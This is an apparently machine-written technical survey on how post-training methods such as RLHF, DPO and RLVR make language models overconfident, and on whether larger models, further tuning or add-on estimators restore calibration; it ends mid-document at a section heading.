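# Restoring Uncertainty in Aligned Language Models: Larger Models, Further Tuning and External Monitors

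## What uncertainty means in a language model and how it is measured

A large language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among them. These probabilities are a natural measure of the model's uncertainty. A model is calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that answers given 70% are right about 70% of the time. Models are often calibrated at the end of their main training run, at least on multiple-choice questions. The further training that turns them into chat assistants often damages calibration, usually by making them overconfident. For example, an assistant may assign 95% to answers that are right much less often.

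Researchers have tried two broad ways to restore the lost uncertainty. One is to change the model by making it larger or tuning it further. The other is to keep the model's weights fixed and add a separate component, such as a second model that estimates whether an answer is right or a controller that withholds doubtful answers. Comparing the two approaches requires care because "uncertainty" refers to several quantities, and a method can restore one but not another.

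### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the model. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions of the same sort.

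Alignment tuning is all the training after pretraining that makes the model follow instructions and preferences. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on example answers to instructions. For instance, in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on datasets such as Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instruction-response pairs that an OpenAI model generated.

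Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several answers they like better, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training then raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method explicitly trains the model to match the probability of an answer to its chance of being right.

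In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code, and awards one point or none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this reward is the same whether the model answers at 51% or 99% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers often run several of these procedures in sequence, which makes it hard to tell from a finished assistant which one distorted its confidence.

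### Where doubt can be read

Token confidence is the reading closest to the machinery. On a multiple-choice question the whole answer is one token, A, B, C or D, and its probability is the confidence. Longer answers are harder. The probability of a string $y$ given a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

$$P(y \text{ given } x) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T.$$

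Here $q_t$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of about 35%, no matter how certain the fact they express. Taking the $T$-th root of the product corrects for length but not for wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate this with the capital of France. A model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and there is no obvious way to convert the token probabilities of those strings into a single confidence in Paris.

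To measure semantic confidence, researchers sample many answers to the same question, use another language model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and group the answers that mean the same. The confidence is the largest group's share of all the answers. If fourteen of twenty answers amount to Paris, the confidence is 70%. This requires twenty generations instead of one. The measure can also be misleading, because an error that the model repeats every time gets full confidence, and a question with several valid answers gets low confidence even if every sample is right.

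Verbalized confidence is easier to obtain, since it only requires asking the model for a number ("I am 80% sure"). It works on almost any task and is close to what users see, because they read the text and not the probabilities behind it. However, the number changes with the phrasing of the request. It also conflates whether the model has a usable internal signal with whether the model puts that signal into words accurately.

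A fourth reading sits between tokens and words. The model sees a question with a proposed answer, and the prompt asks whether the answer is true or false (or right, yes or no). Nobody reads the verdict itself. The confidence is the probability of the token "True" as a share of the two options:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}.$$

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this measure on the models' own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and the measure has been a standard baseline since.

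The last of the five signals is abstention, where the model declines to give a definite answer. It is coarse, with one bit per question, but it is the only signal that changes what the user receives without anyone having to interpret a number.

These channels can disagree badly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) scored the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model in three ways on 1,500 short factual questions. The verbalized numbers and the True/False probabilities both clustered near certainty, whether the answer was right or wrong. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, chance would score the right one higher 50% of the time. The verbalized number did so 55.9% of the time, the True/False probability 59.6%, and agreement among sixteen fresh samples 82.5%.

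Resampling likely has the advantage because it runs the whole generation again, so an answer that came out by luck will often come out differently next time. A stated number and a True/False verdict both come after the model has produced one answer and has it in view. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer coming from the user. However, verbalized confidence in these models is sometimes better calibrated than the raw token probabilities. A claim that some method restored "the model's uncertainty" is therefore incomplete without the channel used to measure it, such as resampling, verbalized confidence or token probabilities.

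Even the sampling signal is only roughly a probability. Matta and colleagues also used two-step questions, where answering the whole question requires answering the second step. Confidence in the whole question should therefore never exceed confidence in the second step when the first step's answer is supplied, but it did in 31% of cases.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right. No finite test can check this for every $p$, so evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

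$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$. A perfect ECE is zero. The value depends on how the bins are drawn, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Zhu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

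The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better, and a model that states 50% every time scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a better score does not show which of the two improved.

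That second quality is discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages from Matta and colleagues above are AUROC values. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates them all without changing their order keeps the same AUROC.

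Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 80% confidence each time, and gets eight right. All ten answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so the ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. But its stated confidence cannot help identify the two mistakes, because it is the same for every answer, and the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. In general, always guessing the base rate $p$ gives an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, with no discrimination between right and wrong answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes this when it reports large drops in ECE and Brier score for agents trained to state their confidence.

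ECE can also mislead by improving when a model becomes more accurate but its confidence stays the same. If a model always states 99% and further training lifts its accuracy from 80% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.09. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports this kind of improvement after reinforcement learning, where the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose.

Users ultimately care about which answers they receive. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers itself rather than declining or deferring, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Either measure is easy to perfect alone, because a system can avoid all mistakes by refusing every question or reach full coverage by answering every one.

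Combining them requires a penalty for errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold $\tau$ and gives $1-\tau$ points for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$ on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when $p$ exceeds $\tau$. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule on a different scale and want benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains.

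The table uses the same ten answers throughout, eight right and two wrong, and varies only the confidence attached to them. The last column assumes that the system answers whenever its confidence is above 85%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Mean score at a threshold of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 | 0 (declines everything) |
| 99% on every answer | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.5 | −0.05 (answers everything) |
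| 99% on right answers, 88% on wrong ones | 0.184 | 0.155 | 1 | −0.05 (answers everything) |
| 90% on right answers, 40% on wrong ones | 0.160 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.12 (answers the eight right ones) |

The top row has by far the best ECE, and the bottom row's is not much better than those of the two overconfident rows. By any practical standard, though, the bottom row is the most useful. The two middle rows have the same score and almost the same ECE, but rescaling could help only the one with 99% and 88%. Those values still rank the answers correctly, so someone with a few hundred graded answers could work out that 88% from this model is a warning. Rescaling can't help if every answer gets 99%, because the confidence levels don't distinguish between answers.

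### The question in 2022 and 2023

The hope that making language models larger would make their uncertainty reliable goes back to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters matched its accuracy well across BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across tasks.

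The prompt format strongly affected the results. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, even in the 52-billion-parameter model, which seemed biased against choosing that option. When the prompt contained no solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. When trained only on trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853. The models could therefore learn to predict their own correctness, but this ability transferred poorly to tasks outside the training set, a weakness that anyone training a model to judge correctness has to address.

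Kadavath and colleagues ran only a quick experiment on tuned models. A model after RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities (a "temperature" of 2.5) largely fixed this on three evaluations. In a choice between two options, that correction turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no such adjustment could undo.

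The best-known evidence that tuning can damage calibration came a year later, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared calibration charts from before and after reinforcement learning, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions with options A to D, the pretrained model's probabilities were close to its accuracy, and tuning made them clearly less accurate as estimates of it. Zhu and colleagues found in the same year as the GPT-4 report that instruction tuning harmed calibration in an open model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) starts from this harm as an established side effect of preference tuning.

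*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at the same probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. This is possible, but the two models also differed in their training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training.

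These models are several generations old, and the charts in the GPT-4 report cover one model on one question format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety results for each family but no calibration figures for any. Newer evidence therefore has to come mostly from outside researchers, who rarely have access to a commercial model's base version.

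### Three meanings of "restore"

The most literal meaning of restoring uncertainty is matching the base model's calibration. The test is whether the tuned model's ECE has fallen back to the base model's, measured on the same questions and through the same channel. The GPT-4 charts made this loss of calibration famous. Matching the base model's ECE is also the least demanding target, since a model that reports 80% confidence on every question can meet it if about 80% of its answers are correct. ECE does not measure accuracy, so a tuned model that meets the target may be much more accurate than its base model or equally accurate.

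Ranking errors well is a separate goal, measured by AUROC. The base model's AUROC is a reference point but not necessarily the upper limit, because an add-on could rank a model's answers better than the base model ranked its own. Tuning may also have inflated the confidence scores without changing the ranking, as in the third row of the table. In that case, the tuned model lost less than its ECE suggests.

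A model can also act on doubt by declining, asking for help, checking again, or passing the question to someone else when the chance of error is too high. Coverage and selective risk measure this behavior at a stated threshold. A model's samples may provide an excellent signal of its uncertainty, yet the model may still answer every question because its training never rewarded it for abstaining. Conversely, a separate component can use that signal to withhold doubtful answers while the model itself still sounds certain.

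## Theory: why pretraining produces calibration and preference tuning can remove it

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token. The loss does not measure whether an answer is true or which strings mean the same thing, so it is not obvious why a base model's confidence should match its accuracy. The usual explanation is that cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore be calibrated. However, no real model reaches that loss, and one that falls short could still have badly wrong confidence.

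*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression. Half the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is severely miscalibrated. Predicting 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

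### Calibration and easy improvements

A weaker kind of optimality does guarantee calibration. Suppose a model states 70% on a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Its average cross-entropy loss on whether it is right is 0.696. Stating 60% instead would lower the loss to 0.673. The model could make this correction with a rule that turns 70% into 60%, without knowing anything more about any question. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its loss, even if the loss is still far from the minimum. They also proved an approximate version, in which the calibration error is small if such rules can lower the loss only slightly, and vice versa.

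A network could implement such a rule with a few extra layers, so a well-trained network has plausibly already made every correction this simple. However, the reduction in loss from a correction is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Correcting a gap of five points lowers the loss only about a quarter as much as correcting a gap of ten, so training only weakly favors correcting the last few points.

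The argument concerns loss on new data. Developers often kept training earlier image classifiers until they fit small datasets perfectly, even after loss on new data had started to rise, and many of those classifiers were overconfident. Pretraining uses so much text that a language model's loss on new data stays close to its loss on training data.

Kalai and colleagues give a shorter argument of the same type. They take all the strings to which the model assigns more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss equals, up to sign, the difference between the share of the model's own output in this set and the share of the training text in it. If the two shares differ, a slightly different $s$ would lower the loss. The argument establishes calibration only at one threshold, a much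 weaker property than a low ECE.

Matching the base model's calibration does not prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with this kind of calibration must make some errors, because it spreads probability over plausible statements that it cannot tell apart. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

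### From tokens to meanings

These arguments cover a predictor that outputs its confidence directly. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to language models answering open questions, which do not output their confidence this way.

They start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible output $z$ for a question $x$ into one of a finite number of groups. If $B$ sorts by meaning, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into the same group. The model's probability for group $k$ is the sum over all the strings in it:

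$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \text{ given } x).$$

The group with the highest probability, $k^*$, is the model's answer, and $\pi_x(k^*)$ is its confidence. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$, the correct answer $y$ falls in the top group a fraction $c$ of the time:

$$\Pr\bigl(B_x(y)=k^* \text{ given } \pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr)=c.$$

$B$ can be any rule, and a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another. On multiple-choice questions, each answer letter is its own group, so the definition reduces to ordinary token calibration.

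An exponential tilt can change the model's confidence by multiplying the probability of each string $z$ by $e^{w(z)}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Nakkiran and colleagues consider tilts in which $w$ is zero outside the top group and depends only on the confidence inside it. To turn 70% into 60%, for example, the tilt multiplies the probability of every string in the top group by 0.643. The group then has 0.45 and everything else has 0.30, so the group's share after rescaling is 60%.

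They prove that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no tilt of this family lowers its cross-entropy loss. As a tilt grows from zero, the loss initially changes at a rate equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how strongly the tilt acts at each confidence level. If the gap is zero at every level, this initial rate is zero, and because the loss is convex in the size of the tilt, no tilt of any size lowers it. If there is a gap at some level, a tilt that acts only at that level will lower the loss.

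The equivalence has a full proof, but it doesn't explain why no useful tilt would remain after pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn. An earlier theorem supports a version of this by showing that minimizing the loss over a somewhat larger class of models removes every improvement that small models can represent. Nobody has proved the conjecture for the way developers train language models.

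### Predicting the answer before writing it

Whether a tilt is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own output. The tilt acts on whole answers, but the model writes one token at a time, so it must adjust the first token according to where the answer is likely to end up. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top group, given the text so far and a candidate next token. If the tilt multiplies the top group by $e^{\tau}$, each candidate's probability is multiplied by

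$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

before rescaling. In the example above, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. A first token that makes "Paris" certain has $g = 1$, and the factor is 0.643. One that rules Paris out has $g = 0$ and a factor of 1. The word "The" may say nothing about which city follows, so $g$ stays at 70% and the factor is 0.75. Since the rescaling also divides by 0.75, the probability of "The" does not change.

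Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, if $g$ is available, a small circuit added to the model could carry out the simple arithmetic. They do not prove that training would find this circuit. Their working hypothesis is that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. For example, the model needs to be able to predict that it would answer Paris in about seven of ten attempts, but it does not need to know which answer is right.

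This condition holds for easy recall but usually fails for long reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and on a hard maths problem it usually cannot predict the result before working through them. The answer depends on computation the model has not yet done, which is why reasoning improves the answer and why the calibration argument fails.

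The hypothesis also applies only to questions similar to the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the text a model learned from is often wrong. It covers only the confidence in the top answer, because correcting the whole distribution over answers would require more tilts than a model can learn. It does not cover verbalized confidence.

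### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of the four datasets they used, GSM8K contains school maths problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition maths problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. The prompts included five solved examples and called for a short phrase, a full sentence or, on the maths sets, a chain of thought. They measured semantic confidence from 50 samples per question, using string matching instead of a second language model for most of the maths answers. They scored calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over confidence values instead of sorting them into bins.

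Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. They were about as well calibrated when answering in a sentence as in a phrase, which supports the idea that calibration applies to an answer's meaning rather than its wording. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

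Comparing models within one lineage gives better evidence about the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of the base model Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. All three share an architecture and pretraining data, so the DPO step most likely caused the miscalibration. This is consistent with the theory, since SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage and one DPO recipe.

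The theory does not guarantee that SFT preserves calibration, either. Cross-entropy calibrates a model to the text it trains on, and the example answers may be few or may differ from the questions used to test the model later. That could explain why Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration.

Chain-of-thought also broke calibration on the maths problems, even in base models, which became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, because separate chains of reasoning led to many different answers. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately. Tuned models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Most current assistants are tuned and also reason before they answer, so the theory gives two reasons not to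 expect them to be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models at five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter on each to output the final answer straight from a GSM8K question. The adapter's target was whatever answer the model would have given, right or wrong. Where the adapter closely matched the model's own distribution, the model was also well calibrated. The match was poor for the chain-of-thought settings and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration error was high in those settings. The evidence is limited to fifteen points on one dataset, but the test could easily have failed, and the prediction can be made without knowing the correct answers.

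The results on scale are the most relevant to whether larger models regain lost uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because training details were often unavailable. Among base models answering directly, accuracy and calibration error were not correlated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token confidence on lettered options, and a small model may have more trouble handling the letters than answering the question. If small base models are already calibrated over meanings, scale can do little to improve that calibration.

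Base models' good calibration on short answers does not carry over to long passages. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. The two should match, but the model's text becomes more unpredictable as it gets longer. Models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters accumulated this error at similar rates.

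### The optimum of preference tuning

Preference tuning replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model after SFT. For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximizes

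$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the tuned model equals the reference and grows as the two differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for this divergence, so a small $\beta$ gives the reward more relative weight.

To find the optimum, one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiates with respect to $\pi(y)$ and sets the result to zero:

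$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, includes a short proof that this optimum is unique. DPO aims at the same distribution. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving this formula for the reward and fitting the tuned model directly to the preference data.

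For two competing answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and only the odds matter:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to the other, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. The odds start at 1.5. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponential is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the odds become 11.1 and the split about 92/8. At $\beta = 0.25$ the exponential is $e^4$, and the split is about 99/1.

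If the reference model was calibrated, its most probable answer was right on 60% of such questions. Tuning has not changed which answer is most probable, so that answer is still right 60% of the time, but the tuned model now gives it a probability of 92% or 99%. Tuning applies the same exponential tilt as in the calibration theorem, but to increase reward instead of accuracy.

Only the ratio of the reward difference to $\beta$ matters, so $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The DPO run in *Know When You're Wrong* used $\beta = 0.05$. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 turns a 60/40 split into 92/8.

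### Size and repeated tuning in the formula

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters and one with a trillion both end up at 92/8 if they start from the same 60/40 split and train on the same reward at the same $\beta$. Size can matter only through the quantities in the formula, most obviously the starting probability. The table shows calibrated reference models of increasing accuracy, with a reward that always favours the model's top answer by one point.

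| Confidence and accuracy before tuning | Confidence at β = 0.5 | Overconfidence | Confidence at β = 0.25 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 31.7 points | 98.8% | 38.8 points |
| 75% | 95.7% | 20.7 points | 99.4% | 24.4 points |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 points | 99.8% | 9.8 points |

Tuning multiplies the odds by the same factor in every row, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is much smaller for the more accurate model. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most ten points. A larger model can therefore have a lower ECE after tuning even if it kept no more of its uncertainty than a smaller one. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in the overconfident models they tested, where accuracy limited how large the calibration error could be but otherwise had little relation to it.

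More tuning on the same reward sharpens the model's distribution further. If developers take the 92/8 model as the new reference and run the same procedure again at $\beta = 0.5$, the odds grow by another factor of 7.4 and the split becomes 99/1, the same as if they had tuned once at $\beta = 0.25$. Further rounds cannot restore the 60/40 split, because each one pushes the odds in the same direction.

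Under this formula, tuning preserves discrimination if the reward favours the top answer by the same amount on every question, because the confidences keep their order. If the advantage varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, the order can change. With $\beta = 0.5$, a top answer that starts at 60% confidence and has a reward advantage of one point ends at 92%, above one that starts at 80% and has no advantage. Reward models that favour confident wording, a bias that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions, could change the order in this way.

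### Where the idealization fails

The example assumed a reward that favours the same answer whether or not it is right. A reward that carries information about correctness can have a different effect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In these terms, an advantage of one point at $\beta = 0.5$ is evidence 7.4 times as likely if the first answer is right as if the second is. If the raters' preferences were that informative, 92% would be the correct confidence, but the model is overconfident because training gives the reward more weight than those preferences justify.

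A suitable reward can correct a wrong distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) considers a reward equal to the logarithm of the true probability divided by the reference probability, suitably scaled. The reward is negative for answers whose reference probability is too high and positive for those where it is too low, and the optimum is exactly the true distribution. Developers can't compute this reward for open questions because they don't know the true probabilities, but they can reward calibration less directly.

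RLVR uses a reward that tracks correctness by design. If the reference model gives a total probability $A$ to right answers, and a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the tuned model's probability of answering correctly is

$$\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A) + A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Dymetman uses this to show how much the effect of $\beta$ depends on the reference model. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

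In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the checker raises the first answer from 60% to 92% on the questions where that answer is right, and raises the second from 40% to 83% on the others. The tuned model's top answer is then always right, so the model is underconfident. Yet *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards are known to worsen calibration. This is probably because the formula allows a separate correction for every training question, but no checker has marked the answers to a new question. On new questions, the model may show partly better knowledge and partly a general tendency to concentrate on one answer. In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO also degraded calibration, even though the preference pairs set correct labels against wrong or empty answers.

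Real training may also overshoot or fall short of the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty in practice often does little more than stopping the training early would. A run that stops early may leave the model's output distribution less sharp than the formula predicts.

The tuned model can also be sharper than the ideal optimum. In that optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so a model with nine equally rewarded answers should keep using all nine. Dymetman tested this on a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, with a reward when the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify. The tuned model conditioned only on the previous token, so it could not represent the ideal solution, but it could have come much closer than it did. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of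 its probability on three sequences, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on a single one. A toy model that could represent the ideal solution still collapsed when $\beta$ was small. Language models are far more flexible, but tuning may still teach them to repeat one rewarded answer more easily than to keep the right proportions among many.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent RLVR methods drop the KL penalty. The objective then has no unique optimum. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the reference model's full variety of correct answers, and nothing holds the probabilities near their starting values. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to maximizing average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting it.

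The reward may also change with the size of the model. Developers often build the reward model from the SFT model, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, so a larger assistant may learn from a larger reward model. A better reward model might favour correct answers more reliably, which would reduce the harm to calibration. It might also separate the answers by wider margins, which at the same $\beta$ would sharpen the assistant's output distribution more. The formula does not determine which effect is larger, so finding out requires measurements on tuned models of different sizes.

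## Comparisons across model sizes: does scale restore calibration?

If larger models lost less of their uncertainty during tuning, the problem would shrink on its own as developers built larger models. The formula for preference tuning gives no reason to expect this, but real training departs from the formula, so researchers have to measure the effect of size. Most of the evidence comes from model families, which are models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with a base and a tuned version of each size.

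A larger model is better at expressing uncertainty only if it is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. A lower ECE in the larger models of a family would not be enough to show this, because ECE can also fall when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same.

### Size before tuning

Early evidence suggested that scale improves calibration. A year after Kadavath and colleagues reported this improvement, Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a suite of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so size is almost the only difference between them. Comparisons of commercial model families are rarely this well controlled.

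The comparison covered eight models of different sizes and three tasks. When predicting a token at a random position in ordinary text, every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, and size made little difference. When predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, which tests recall of facts, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, all eight models did only slightly better than guessing, yet ECE fell steadily as size increased.

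Accuracy can't explain the MMLU result. The larger models' confidences moved into a lower and narrower range, which Zhu and colleagues took as a possible sign that these models were more aware of their limits. But a guess among four options is right about 25% of the time, so a model that cannot answer the questions can also lower its ECE by spreading its probability more evenly over the four letters. Its confidence would still not separate its right guesses from its wrong ones. ECE alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

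During training, accuracy on ordinary text also kept rising in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters long after ECE had settled at a low level. This fits the later finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that calibration over meanings was unrelated to accuracy in base models that answer directly.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison on four other families. ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, while LLaMA had some outliers. They listed larger models among the possible ways to improve calibration. However, FLAN-T5 was the only instruction-tuned family of the four, and its tuning was supervised. Their own tuning experiments all used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they could not test whether greater size restores the calibration lost in tuning.

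### Size after tuning

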